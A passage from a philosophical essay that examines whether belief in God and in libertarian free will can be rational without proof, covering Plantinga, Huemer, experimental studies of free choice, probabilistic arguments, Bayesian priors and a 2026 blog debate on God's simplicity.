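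Plantinga takes the idea from Calvin, who thought that God had given everyone a natural tendency to believe in him, and that sin had partly suppressed it. A person who looks at the stars and finds herself believing that God made them need not be using an argument from design. Plantinga adds that basing faith on argument would be a nuisance, because the believer would have to keep checking the philosophy journals to see whether a critic such as Flew had found a good objection.

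Plantinga's position conflicts with classical foundationalism, which holds that all our other beliefs rest on a foundation of basic beliefs, and that only certain kinds of belief are fit to be basic. A belief qualifies if it is self-evident, so that anyone who understands it can see that it is true, or "incorrigible", meaning that the believer could not be wrong about it. Some versions add beliefs that are evident to the senses, such as the belief that there is a tree ahead. The belief that God exists is none of these, so classical foundationalists think that a believer needs evidence for it.

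Plantinga first objects that the list of beliefs that can be rational without argument is too short. He believes that he had lunch today. He does not infer this from anything, and it is neither self-evident nor something he can now perceive. Yet he is surely not irrational to believe it. The same goes for his belief that the person he is talking to has thoughts and feelings. Adding what we perceive to the list allows belief in a tree in front of us, but not beliefs about the past or other people's minds.

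Plantinga also applies the criterion to itself. Under it, a belief is properly basic only if it is self-evident, incorrigible or evident to the senses. The criterion meets none of these conditions, because plenty of people understand it and reject it, people who believe it could be wrong, and nobody can see or touch it. So a classical foundationalist must support it with beliefs that do qualify, rather than treat it as basic. Plantinga knows of nobody who has done so. He allows that such support might exist, but thinks it unwise to accept the criterion until somebody finds it.

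This is a strong case against classical foundationalism, but someone can reject that view and still think that belief in God needs evidence. For example, they could accept as foundational any belief that nearly everyone takes as basic, which would include belief in other people and the past but exclude belief in God. Plantinga replies that this criterion also fails its own test, since it is not something that nearly everyone takes as basic. He says the critic must now find a criterion that excludes belief in God, does not exclude itself, and that there is some reason to accept.

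But the critic may not need a complete criterion to see a difference between belief in God and these other beliefs. Nobody could hold a conversation without believing in other people, or plan a day without trusting her memory, whereas millions of people manage well enough without believing in God. Calvin would say that these people have suppressed a natural tendency, but he would have to believe in God already to say so. Still, a belief can be reasonable even if a person could do without it. Plantinga could easily live without his belief about lunch, though not without memory altogether.

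Basic beliefs can still have grounds. When I see a child crying over a grazed knee, I believe she is in pain without inferring it from her tears. But my belief would be unjustified if I had not seen or heard her. Plantinga thinks that a person's circumstances can ground beliefs about God in the same way. Someone who has done something mean may feel that God disapproves, and someone whose life is going well may feel grateful to God. Strictly speaking, he says, the basic belief is usually a specific one, such as "God disapproves of what I have done", which obviously entails that God exists.

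One could object that a guilty person is aware only of her guilt and interprets it as God's disapproval. Plantinga's comparison with pain partly answers this, since I cannot feel a child's pain either. But if I am unsure whether the child is in pain, I can ask her or see how she reacts when offered ice cream. It is less clear how the guilty person could check whether God disapproves.

Other theists compare faith to trust between people. An article in Church Life Journal quotes Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who said that two people who treat their love as a hypothesis that needs constant testing will destroy it. That may well be true of love, but as the article admits in a note, lovers hardly ever doubt that the other person exists, while atheists do doubt that God exists. The article replies that God's love is not distinct from God's existence, so trusting one means trusting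 the other, but someone who is not yet a theist has no reason to accept that.

### The Great Pumpkin

In Charles Schulz's comic strip *Peanuts*, a boy called Linus believes that the Great Pumpkin rises from the pumpkin patch every Halloween with presents for children. If belief in God can be properly basic, as Plantinga holds, it seems that Linus's belief could be too, and that anybody could excuse any superstition by calling it basic.

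Plantinga answers first that rejecting one criterion does not commit him to accepting everything it excluded. The logical positivists, philosophers active mainly between the world wars, held roughly that a sentence is meaningless unless observation could verify it or it is true by definition. Most philosophers came to reject this criterion, but that did not oblige them to find meaning in "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe". They could still call it nonsense without first finding a better criterion.

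Plantinga then explains how to look for a criterion of proper basicality. He says we should start with examples of beliefs that are clearly reasonable without argument in certain circumstances, and of beliefs that clearly are not. We then form a general hypothesis and test it against the examples, revising either where necessary. This is a sensible method that philosophers use to test many general claims. But people will start with different examples. A Christian will count belief in God among the reasonable ones, and an atheist will not. Plantinga accepts this, writing that the Christian community is "responsible to its set of examples, not to theirs."

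A community of Pumpkin believers could say the same. Plantinga distinguishes the two beliefs by arguing that God has given us a natural tendency to see his hand in the world, while nothing has given us a tendency to believe in the Great Pumpkin, because it doesn't exist. But this helps only those who already agree with him about what exists. Linus could reply that the Great Pumpkin has given sincere children a tendency to believe in him, and that doubters have suppressed theirs.

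Plantinga admits that a criterion reached in this way may be useless in an argument with someone who starts from different examples, but he denies that this makes rationality a matter of opinion. If a theist and an atheist disagree about whether belief in God is properly basic, at least one of them is wrong, even if neither can convince the other. That is a fair point, but an undecided person cannot use the theory to work out which of them is right.

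Plantinga claims little when he calls a belief rational. In this essay he mainly means that the believer has not violated any duty about how to form her beliefs. He says that a child is within her rights to believe what her elders teach her. If so, a child raised in a village of people who believe in the Great Pumpkin is also within her rights, at least at first. That seems correct, since we would not call her irrational, though we would expect her to start wondering after a few Halloweens without presents.

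Whether a basic belief remains rational as a person learns more is therefore at least as important as where it came from. Philosophers call a reason to give up a belief a defeater. If I seem to see a tree ahead, I may believe that there is one. But if someone reliable tells me that the area is full of convincing fake trees, I should no longer take my experience at face value. Plantinga holds that beliefs about God can be defeated in the same way. Suppose somebody gives a believer a plausible argument that a good God would not allow evil. She now needs a reason to think that the argument fails, though she can get it from a reliable authority instead of working it out herself. If she finds one, her belief can still be basic, since the argument's failure is not her reason for believing in God.

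An educated adult who has heard the usual objections cannot answer them just by saying that her belief is basic. Flew would agree, but he and Plantinga still disagree about what a believer needs before anyone objects. Flew thinks she needs grounds that she can produce, while Plantinga thinks being in the right circumstances can be enough.

### Free choice and the way things seem

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended free will in a similar way in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He thought we have a natural conviction that we act freely, or have what he called "active power". Children have this conviction before anyone teaches them philosophy, and adults rely on it whenever they deliberate, make a promise or blame themselves. Reid took it to be part of our constitution, like our trust in our senses and memory. He argued that if one of our natural faculties deceived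 us, we would have no reason to trust the others. He concluded that the burden of proof lies with those who deny that we are free.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a general principle, phenomenal conservatism, that would explain why Reid's conviction is reasonable. According to this principle, if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, as long as she has no defeaters (reasons to doubt it). The principle covers the tree I seem to see, the lunch I seem to remember, and the claim that nothing can be both red and green all over at once. Huemer argues that even people who reject the principle rely on it, because they reject it based on what seems true to them.

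Timothy O'Connor, a libertarian, reasons in much the same way about choice. Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, quote him as saying that when he decides, his reasons do not seem to cause his decision. He seems to produce it himself in light of his reasons, and it seems he could have decided differently. He grants that this could be an illusion, but he thinks we should assume that things are much as they appear unless we have strong reasons not to. Otherwise, he argues, we would end up doubting most of what we think we know about the world.

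Critics think Huemer's principle sets too low a standard for justification. Suppose a man wants so badly for his daughter to be a gifted pianist that her playing sounds gifted to him, and he has no idea that his wish has affected his hearing. According to the principle, he has some justification for believing that she is talented. That is hard to accept if his own wish produced the appearance. Huemer can reply that the man is doing the best he can with what he has, and that he would acquire a defeater as soon as he learned of his wish's influence. Even so, the case is a warning for believers in free will, because many of them want to be free and this wish may affect how things seem to them.

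The principle also seems to support Linus's belief in the Great Pumpkin. If it seems to him that the Great Pumpkin exists, he has some justification for believing it. But his friends' testimony and the Great Pumpkin's repeated failure to appear on Halloween give him plenty of defeaters. Huemer can therefore agree that the belief is unreasonable without needing a rule that excludes it from the start.

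Belief in free choice has one clear advantage over belief in God as a belief held without proof, because nearly everyone deliberates. Van Inwagen has argued that anyone who deliberates about two courses of action shows that she believes both are possible for her. Other philosophers think deliberating requires only that she not know which she will do. A man can deliberate about whether to leave by a door that he doesn't know is locked. He could not do so if he knew about the lock, but his deliberating does not show that he can leave that way.

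### Do our choices seem undetermined?

Reid and O'Connor may be right that we should generally trust the way things seem, but it is less obvious how our choices seem to us. The seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, a determinist, thought that people believe they are free because they are aware of their actions and desires but not of what causes those desires. He imagined a stone that becomes conscious as it flies through the air. It would notice its effort to keep moving, not know that it had been thrown, and think it was flying of its own free will.

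*The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias 2023) explains a distinction by the philosopher Terry Horgan that makes Spinoza's suggestion more precise. A choice can fail to seem determined by earlier events without seeming *not* determined by them. Similarly, when a letter arrives with no name on the envelope, I do not see who sent it, but I also do not see that nobody did. Horgan thinks we can tell by introspection that our choices do not seem determined. He doubts that we can tell by introspection whether they seem undetermined, and he suspects that people who say we can have confused the two.

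Philosophers who examine their own experience of choosing give opposite reports. C. A. Campbell, a libertarian, could not help believing that it lay with him "which of two genuinely open possibilities I adopt". John Stuart Mill found no such belief in himself. He said that if he decides not to murder someone, he is aware that he could have done it only if he had wanted to commit the crime more than he dreaded it. According to Mill, whenever we picture ourselves acting otherwise, we picture ourselves knowing or wanting something different. Each report closely fits the theory its author held, which is a reason to suspect that the theory influenced the report.

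*The Phenomenology of Free Will* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment, published by the psychologist Honoria Wells in 1927, that suggests how a theory can influence such reports. Over hundreds of trials, Wells and five other trained observers chose which of two liquids to drink and reported everything they noticed as they chose. Their descriptions were mostly passive, and one observer said that a drink had seemed to attract him. Later they reported that something was escaping them, and they were told to watch for it. They soon began to report a feeling of the self in action, in terms they knew from the theoretical literature. They may have learned to notice something real, or to describe their choices as the theory did.

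Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 students in introductory philosophy courses, none of whom had yet studied free will, to imagine making a difficult decision and then thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". When asked what they would mean by this, 62% chose the answer that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35% chose the libertarian answer, that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3% chose neither.

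The same researchers asked twelve people to think aloud while choosing one of three flats to live in. They said things like "Five miles from campus — that's too far", and none of them mentioned a self that settled an otherwise undetermined choice. This is weak evidence, since people do not usually mention what they take for granted, and most of the twelve found the choice easy. The researchers called their studies preliminary.

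Deery and colleagues thought the survey had serious faults. It asked about a past decision, so people may have been reporting a belief about the decision rather than an experience of it. It also asked about difficult decisions, and someone who says he could not have chosen differently may only be expressing commitment, as Martin Luther did when he reportedly said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." It was also unclear whether the students understood what it would mean for everything to be exactly the same.

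They ran three studies of their own with participants recruited online. Each participant considered a simple choice and said whether it felt as if she could choose either option. Those who said yes then learned about determinism, under the name "causal completeness". One example was Barack Obama's choice of Joe Biden as his running mate. If determinism is true and we could replay the whole past up to that moment, including everything in Obama's mind, he would make the same choice again. The researchers tested participants' understanding of this, corrected any mistakes, and dropped anyone who still got it wrong.

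The remaining participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that determinism conflicted with what they had reported. In the first study, the statement was that, if determinism is true, there was "something mistaken" about how the decision felt (or, for a past decision, about what they had said). In the later studies, it was that, if determinism is true, they could not really have chosen differently. A rating above 4 means the person saw a conflict.

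| Situation | People | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining steering a sled left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Looking back on an imagined sled ride | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagining a choice between two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Really choosing between two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Really choosing between a tree charity and a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
| Really choosing between two buttons, one with a five-cent bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
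| Not knowing which button had the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

In the first six situations, people tended to think that if determinism was true, they had not been as free to choose as they felt. Whether the choice was real or imaginary made no significant difference, nor did its moral importance. The last group answered a different question, whether determinism would mean they had known for sure which button had the bonus. They tended to say no, so people were not simply agreeing with any statement that mentioned determinism.

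The result does not seem to come from people who misunderstood determinism. In the imaginary charity choice, those who needed correction during the training averaged 4.82, and those who understood it straight away averaged 5.96. But the training itself may have affected the answers, because it told everyone that, according to determinism, Obama's decision "had to happen". Participants who had just read this may well have agreed that they could not have chosen differently, whatever their own choice felt like. The researchers reply that the first study asked about a mistaken feeling instead and got a similar result. But its participants had gone through the same training, and the first sled group had the lowest average of the six.

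The researchers also argue that the last row counts against the suggestion that "I can choose either" means only "I don't know which I will choose". But it does not test that directly, because those participants were reporting that they did not know where the bonus was, and someone can know which button she will press without knowing where the bonus is.

Nahmias and Deery reached opposite results in these studies and later wrote about the subject together. They consider the evidence extremely limited and mixed. The surveys also asked different questions. Nahmias asked students what they meant by "could have chosen otherwise", while Deery asked participants whether a feeling could be accurate if determinism was true. A person might give the compatibilist answer to the first question and the libertarian answer to the second without contradicting herself, particularly if she had never thought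 about either before.

Most people may feel that their choices are undetermined, but Deery has offered a possible explanation of the feeling that does not require them to be right. Suppose a colleague phones on your day off, probably to ask you to come in to work, when you have promised to play football with your children. To decide whether to answer, you imagine what will happen if you do and if you don't. While you compare the two, you treat your choice as open and ignore whatever might already be causing it, because you could not plan very well otherwise. If somebody then asks you to think of the same choice as an event in a deterministic world, it can have only one outcome. The two ways of thinking seem to conflict, so your choice seems undetermined. But they may both be accurate, like views of a building from across the street and from a distant hill.

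If something like this is true, people would have the same feeling whether or not determinism was true, so the feeling would be poor evidence that determinism is false, and the explanation would be a defeater for the libertarian's belief. O'Connor could reply that we would also have the same visual experiences if we were dreaming, and we still trust our eyes. The cases are not quite alike, though, because I can go and touch a tree that I suspect is fake, but nobody can go back to the moment of a choice, with everything exactly as it was, and see whether she chooses differently. Deery and colleagues think that most people have the feeling, but they decline to treat it as evidence that our choices are undetermined.

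The belief that we can sometimes do otherwise survives this better than the belief that our choices are undetermined. It seems true to almost everyone, and compatibilists can accept it. They may say that I could have answered the phone in the same ordinary sense that a fallen leaf could have landed somewhere else if the wind had been a little stronger, an example from 3:16 AM's *questioning willusionism*. Huemer's principle gives us some justification for believing in that kind of free will, and anyone who wants us to give up the belief must supply a defeater.

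Libertarians are also incompatibilists, and nobody could learn that incompatibilism is true from how a choice feels. Incompatibilism is a claim about what freedom requires, and a person might feel that a choice was undetermined even if that was not what made it free. Libertarians therefore need something like the Consequence Argument. They can still appeal to how things seem, because Huemer's principle applies to what seems true on reflection as well as to what we see and feel. Van Inwagen's verdict about Alice in her prison seems obvious to him, so if the principle is right, he has some justification for believing it even though he has not proved it. The verdict does not seem obvious to many compatibilists who have thought about the same case, and the principle gives them no reason to believe it because it seems obvious to him.

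## Belief on probable grounds

A philosopher who does not find van Inwagen's verdict about Alice obvious might still think it is probably right. Many people are similarly inclined to accept each premise of the best arguments for God and for libertarian free will, though without great confidence. It may not follow that they should be inclined to accept the conclusions of those arguments.

### Plausible premises

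For many years, William Lane Craig's test for a good argument was whether it was valid and each premise was more plausible than its denial. Craig (2016) explains the test's appeal in *#468 Deductive Arguments and Probability* by saying that if you think each premise is true and see that together they imply the conclusion, it seems you ought to think the conclusion is true. In March 2016 he wrote in his newsletter that if the premises are only 51% probable, the conclusion is at least 51% probable. A critic replied in The Secular Frontier's *William Lane Craig’s Logic Lesson* (2016) that this principle is false.

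The critic was right, as a simple case shows. Suppose someone draws one of ten tickets, numbered 1 to 10, at random. The probability that the number is 6 or lower is 0.6, and so is the probability that it is 5 or higher. If both claims are true, the number must be 5 or 6. This argument is valid and both its premises are plausible, but the probability of its conclusion is only 0.2.

Craig had already begun to change his mind. The philosopher Timothy McGrew had criticised tests like his in a paper with John DePoe, and in August 2015 McGrew wrote to Craig with the example of a lottery. If a fair lottery has many tickets and exactly one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they will all lose, because one has to win. In April 2016 Craig conceded that his test was inadequate. He now says that the premises guarantee a conclusion is more probable than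 not only if they are more likely than not to all be true together.

We have already seen that doubts about the premises add up. The reason is that the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is, and the probability of that cannot be greater than the sum of the doubts about each premise. So, for any number of premises:

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

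Here p₁ is the probability of the first premise, and so on. In the ticket example, the two doubts are 0.4 each, so the minimum is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The conclusion's probability equals this minimum because no number is both higher than 6 and lower than 5, so the doubts never overlap. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others, some of the doubts overlap, and the probability that all the premises are true is the product of their probabilities.

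| Premises | Guaranteed minimum | All true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Two at 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Three at 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Two at 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Five at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

Even Craig has mixed up the last two columns. A reader named Charles told him that he found each premise of the kalam argument 60% convincing and worried that this obliged him to reject the conclusion. In *Probability and Faith*, Craig answers that the probability of the conclusion can be no lower than 36%. That is true if the premises are independent, but otherwise the probability could be as low as 20%.

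His main point to Charles is correct, though. These figures are lower bounds, and a conclusion can be much more probable than the premises of any one argument for it. For example, suppose the premises are that the number on the ticket is 6 or lower and that it is 5 or higher. Together they imply that the number is neither 1 nor 10. That conclusion has a probability of 0.8, because it is also true on most draws that make one of the premises false. Similarly, the universe might have a cause even if it had no beginning, as Aquinas thought possible. Suppose Charles assigns a 0.36 probability to both kalam premises being true together, and a 0.3 probability to the universe having a cause if they are not both true. His credence in a cause should be 0.36 plus 0.3 times 0.64, or about 0.55.

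But only the first 0.36 of this comes from the argument. Charles needs another reason for the rest, and an atheist may not have one.

Craig thinks his arguments pass the stricter test. He regards the first kalam premise as virtually certain, so the conclusion's minimum probability is practically that of the second premise, which he puts well above 50%. But getting from a cause to God requires more premises. If there are three (that the cause is a person, that he is all-powerful and all-knowing, and that he is perfectly good), the argument has five premises in total. If each is 90% probable, the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 50% probable.

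Kevin Scharp, a philosopher who debated Craig, complained that "more probable than not" is not enough for belief. In *Probabilities, Deductive Arguments And Theology Don't Add Up*, a self-published criticism of Craig, Hill (2023) imagines a sack with 510 black balls and 490 white ones. Someone about to draw a ball without looking should think black slightly more likely, but it would be odd for her to believe that the ball will be black. Craig has called this kind of reluctance a matter of personal psychology. But I doubt many people who say they believe in God mean that they think there is a 51% chance he exists. Someone with that credence might more naturally call herself an agnostic who leans towards theism.

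### The mistake in the book

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a puzzle now known as the preface paradox. A careful historian publishes a book after checking every statement in it, and she believes each one. But she knows that long books always contain errors, so she also believes that at least one of her statements is false, and she says so in the preface. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems perfectly sensible.

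Suppose the book makes 500 independent statements, and her credence in each is 0.99. The probability that they are all true is then less than 0.01, so she can consistently be almost sure of each statement and almost sure that at least one is false.

It seems that a person can rationally believe many things separately without rationally believing that they are all true. One could reply to McGrew's lottery example that each ticket holder should believe only that her ticket will very probably lose, not that it will. That is harder to say of the historian, who has found the documents in the archive. If we deny that she believes what she has written, we will have to deny that people believe most of what they think they know.

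A Christian can therefore believe each article of a long creed and still expect to find that she was wrong about something, as can a philosopher with views on fifty topics. But neither can use all those beliefs as premises of a single argument and expect to be as sure of the conclusion as she is of each premise. Craig's old test was mistaken because it assessed the premises one at a time, although the argument depends on all of them being true together.

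### Evidence that accumulates

Added evidence can strengthen the case for a belief, whereas each added premise gives a deductive argument another way to fail. John Henry Newman, the English theologian who became a Catholic cardinal, compared strict demonstration to an iron rod and the grounds of faith to a cable, whose threads are weak separately but together can hold as much as the rod.

In *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870), Newman points out that we are all certain that Great Britain is an island, though hardly anyone could prove it. We learned it at school, we have seen the maps, and nobody we know has contradicted it. He thought that such reasoning is often too delicate to set out in formal steps, and that a person relies on trained judgment to decide what the evidence supports. This describes well how a doctor or a detective works, but it is less helpful when two people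 of good judgment look at the same evidence and disagree, as they do about God.

Basil Mitchell, an Oxford philosopher, developed the idea in *The Justification of Religious Belief* (1973). He imagines a ship in a storm. The navigator has calculated that there is no land for many miles, so when the officer on watch reports a lighthouse, the navigator reasonably suspects a mistake. Then the lookout reports land. The navigator could explain that away too, since clouds can look like a coast, but by now he ought to wonder about his calculations. Mitchell thought that historians and literary critics often argue like this, and that the case for Christianity could be rational in the same way even if nobody could calculate its probability.

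Antony Flew had objected that if one leaky bucket will not hold water, there is no reason to think that ten can. The objection is fair if each argument is a fallacy, but the officer's report was a real though inconclusive reason to think that there was land.

Richard Swinburne, another Oxford philosopher and the best-known defender of a cumulative case for God, makes this more precise in *The Existence of God* (1979). He calls an argument "C-inductive" if its premises raise the probability of the conclusion, and "P-inductive" if they make it more probable than not. He thinks several facts, such as the existence of the universe and its orderly laws, each give a good C-inductive argument for God. He thinks all the evidence together, including reports of religious experience and the evidence against God, gives a P-inductive one.

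Hill objects that buying a lottery ticket raises the probability of winning but leaves you far more likely to lose. This is true and illustrates Swinburne's distinction well. The purchase gives you a C-inductive argument that you will win, but nothing close to a P-inductive one. The objection would be a problem for Swinburne only if he had treated C-inductive arguments as P-inductive.

McGrew and DePoe (2013), in *Natural Theology and the Uses of Argument*, also find a use for "weak" arguments in a cumulative case. Craig agrees, and compares the arguments for God to the evidence at a trial, where no single item might be enough to convict. His comparison needs some care because his own arguments are deductive, so a theist needs only one of them to be sound. If she had three such arguments, each with an independent 0.3 chance of being sound, the probability that at least one was sound would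 be about 0.66.

But arguments for the same conclusion are never quite independent in this way, because if there is no God, all three are unsound. Someone who gives atheism a probability of 0.6 can consistently give each argument a 0.3 chance of being sound, since the arguments may all fail in the same circumstances. She would then have no reason to raise her credence in God above 0.4. Whether the arguments should change her credence depends on how strongly the evidence behind them favours theism and how probable theism was to start with.

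### Weighing the evidence

Bayes's rule combines these two things. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.1, for example, equals odds of 1 to 9. To account for a piece of evidence, we multiply the odds by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 0.1 in theism. She considers two independent facts, perhaps that the universe's laws allow life and that some living things are conscious, and judges each to be five times more likely if theism is true than if atheism is. Her odds on theism rise from 1:9 to 25:9, a probability of about 0.74. Together, the two facts have taken her from confident atheism to fairly confident theism, though neither would have been enough alone.

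She then considers how much animals suffer, and judges that amount of suffering ten times more likely if atheism is true than if God exists. Her odds that God exists fall to 25 to 90, a probability of about 0.22.

Suppose her brother agrees with her about the first two facts but starts with a credence of 0.001 in theism. Those facts raise his odds from 1:999 to 25:999, a credence of about 0.02, before he considers the animals. They have the same evidence and agree about how strongly it supports theism, yet she thinks God probably exists and he thinks it very unlikely.

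These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. We cannot count how many universes with a God contain consciousness, as we can count how many smokers get lung cancer. A theist also has to say how likely God would be to create conscious beings, which depends on what God would want. The rule is still useful because both sides have to consider how likely the evidence would be on the other side's view as well as on their own, and to include the evidence they would prefer to ignore.

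They must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The woman may multiply by five a second time only if the first fact doesn't make the second more likely, whether we assume theism or atheism. She couldn't include a third factor for the existence of scientists, because scientists are conscious beings and she has already counted those.

Some Christian philosophers try to argue without a prior probability. According to the Evangelical Philosophical Society's *The End and Purpose of Ramified Natural Theology*, Timothy and Lydia McGrew's case for the resurrection of Jesus uses only "Bayes factors", the numbers by which the evidence multiplies the odds. Such a case can show which of two worldviews the evidence favours without assuming either of them. But it can't establish what anyone should believe without a prior probability, which the brother and sister still needed after agreeing on a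 factor of 25.

### Free agents as evidence

Reflections on What Matters' *The Argument From Agential Freedom* is a recent contribution to a cumulative case for theism. Its author, J.P. Andrew, argues that we might expect people to deliberate and act for reasons if a rational agent created the world, but that this is surprising if the world is fundamentally impersonal. The fact that people do so is therefore some evidence for theism, though he does not say how much.

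Andrew considers the reply that evolution explains why there are agents, because animals that can plan tend to survive. He answers that evolution could produce agents only in a universe where physical systems can reason, and that we still need to know why ours is such a universe. That answer is reasonable, but a naturalist can point out that human reasoning depends heavily on the brain. A stroke can take away a person's language, and a few drinks can ruin her judgment. God could have created agents who reason without brains, whereas a naturalist has to expect something physical to do the reasoning. A fair assessment therefore has to include both the existence of agents, which may favour theism, and their dependence on brains, which favours naturalism.

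The philosopher Paul Draper has criticised theists for stopping too early in this way, and he has also built a cumulative case against theism. In a 1989 paper, he argued that pain and pleasure mostly help animals to survive and reproduce, whether or not they do anyone any moral good. On his view, we would expect this if nobody had arranged the world for our benefit or harm, but it is much more surprising if a perfectly good God arranged it.

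### Where theism should start

Draper adds that naturalism is at least as probable as theism before we look at the evidence. When Craig objected to one of Draper's arguments, a critic replied in The Secular Frontier's *Draft* (2019) that Craig had confused prior probability with intrinsic probability. A hypothesis's prior probability depends partly on our background information, while its intrinsic probability depends only on what the hypothesis says, for example on how much it claims. Draper was comparing intrinsic probabilities, so Craig could not refute him by pointing to background information that supports God. A theist may still use that information, but should count it only once, along with the rest of the evidence.

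Draper's argument for this ranking, as Hill reports it, treats naturalism and supernaturalism as equally probable to begin with. But theism is only one kind of supernaturalism. There might instead be many gods, or a creator who is indifferent to us. If all these views have to share supernaturalism's probability, theism must be less probable than naturalism.

In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted that the question of God's existence was one of probability, and argued that the balance of probabilities was against God. One of his reasons was that every person we know of acts through a body. A person's decision to raise an arm depends on nerves and muscles, which are the product of a long evolutionary history. Theists propose a person whose decisions take effect without any mechanism. Mackie thought that nothing in our experience gives the existence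 of such a person a reasonable starting probability.

Graham Oppy compares how much theists and naturalists have to believe in. Both believe in the natural world, but the theist also believes in God, so she needs to show that her larger theory explains something the smaller one does not. Oppy thinks she cannot. If we ask why there is anything at all, she will say that God exists necessarily or that his existence has no explanation, and a naturalist can say either of those things about the first state of the universe. This is a strong argument if the two theories explain everything equally well. Swinburne and Andrew deny that they do, and if they are right, the theist's extra belief gives her a better explanation.

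### Is God simple?

Swinburne answers all these critics that theism is an extremely simple hypothesis, because it involves one thing, of one kind, with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom. He argues that a limited god would be less simple, because we would have to ask why he had exactly that much power. Scientists also prefer zero or infinity to some particular number in between, other things being equal. For example, they once assumed that light travelled infinitely fast, and gave this up only when measurements showed that it did not.

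The biologist Richard Dawkins attacked Swinburne's claim in a 1996 newspaper review, and, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023), the two were still debating it in June 2023. Dawkins thinks a being that could keep track of every particle in the universe would have to be enormously complex. If he means that it would need many parts, Swinburne can reply that God has no parts, but that leaves unexplained how something without parts can know so much.

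The same dispute arose again among bloggers in August 2026, when Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, debated the existence of God with the philosopher Richard Chappell. Adelstein said that the world contains minds, physical things and abstract objects, and that theism is the hypothesis that one of these, mind, exists without limit. He compared it to the theory that the laws of nature are the same everywhere, which is simpler than any theory on which they fail in some random region.

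Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied on 19 August in *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* (2026). He asks us to imagine that people seriously debated whether aliens had helped Napoleon. The theory would explain how Napoleon rose from nowhere and won battles in which he was badly outnumbered, and if the aliens were hiding, that would explain why nobody saw them. Alexander objects that a powerful hidden being who wanted something to happen can explain anything, so we should give such explanations a low probability before we look at how well they fit the facts. He thinks this applies to God as much as to aliens, and that it is why he was an atheist before he had weighed any of the arguments.

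Alexander admits that this attitude is dangerous, because it would have led people to dismiss aeroplanes in 1850 and atheism for most of history. It also needs an exception for burglars, since they too are hidden and have purposes. In a later post, Alexander explains that a burglary is a good explanation of a missing television because we already know that burglars exist, but we have no such independent knowledge of gods.

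Adelstein answered that God explains about thirty features of the world, not one or two oddities. Alexander replied that the aliens could also explain thirty features of Napoleon's career, including each of his victories. If every victory came from the same unusual talent, a historian who multiplied the odds once for each battle would be double counting, and would soon be certain of the alien explanation. Adelstein's list is more varied, but several of the things he says God would want, such as living creatures and agents who can think, are plainly connected.

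Alexander first argued that removing a mind's limits doesn't make it simpler, because it means adding abilities. If removing limits made things simpler, a starship would be simpler than a biplane. A reader pointed out that this confused how hard a thing is to build with how hard it is to describe. Alexander agreed that he had put it badly and tried again with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By his figures, a file describing a worm's brain takes up a few hundred kilobytes, the early language model GPT-1 about 100 megabytes, and the much more capable GPT-5 about 10 terabytes. If better minds take longer files to describe, he argued, the best possible mind can hardly have the shortest description.

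I don't think this follows. A program that plays perfect chess by working through every possible game is quite short, though it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. The chess programs people use are far longer because they need shortcuts, and they don't play perfectly. So an unlimited ability can sometimes be simpler than a limited one. Alexander himself accepts that a fairly short program could, in principle, run every other program.

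But logicians proved in the 1930s that no program, however long, could answer every question about arithmetic. An all-knowing mind could answer them all, so by this measure God has no finite complexity. Then either theism is hopeless from the start or the measure does not apply to God. Theists will say it does not apply, because God's mind is not a computation. They can add that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that the description of God would be very short in a language with "mind" as a basic term.

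The real disagreement seems to me to be whether mind is basic. Adelstein thinks it is, meaning that minds do not reduce to anything else. Alexander grants that consciousness may turn out to be special, but he thinks we know how thinking works and that brains do it with ordinary cells, which would be strange if thought were basic. Damage to particular parts of the brain also takes away particular abilities. If Alexander is right about thinking, an unlimited mind might have unlimited experiences without being able to work anything out. Adelstein concedes that the step from an unlimited mind to an all-knowing and all-powerful one is the weakest part of his case.

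As a fallback, he suggests that even a sceptic should allow at least a 1% chance that some account of God's simplicity succeeds, and that if it does, God has an intrinsic probability of at least 1%. Together these give theism a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Six independent facts, each five times as likely if theism is true, would raise 1 in 10,000 to about 0.61. Alexander objects that the same reasoning would work for gremlins. Physicists have not managed to reconcile quantum mechanics with the theory of gravity, and someone could propose that perfectly simple gremlins smooth over the differences. Nobody gives that theory a probability of 1 in 10,000 merely because the gremlins might be simple. Alexander admits, though, that he has no general solution to arguments that draw a large result from a small chance of something extraordinary.

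Alexander's penalty for hidden beings is a good rule for aliens and conspiracies, where we know roughly what the being would have to be like and have looked for such things before. The right size of the penalty for God is less clear. A prior of 0.1 seems generous to me, and 0.001 does not seem unreasonable, but I cannot derive either from a neutral definition of simplicity. As the brother and sister found, the choice of prior within that range can decide the question.

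### Libertarian free will as a theory

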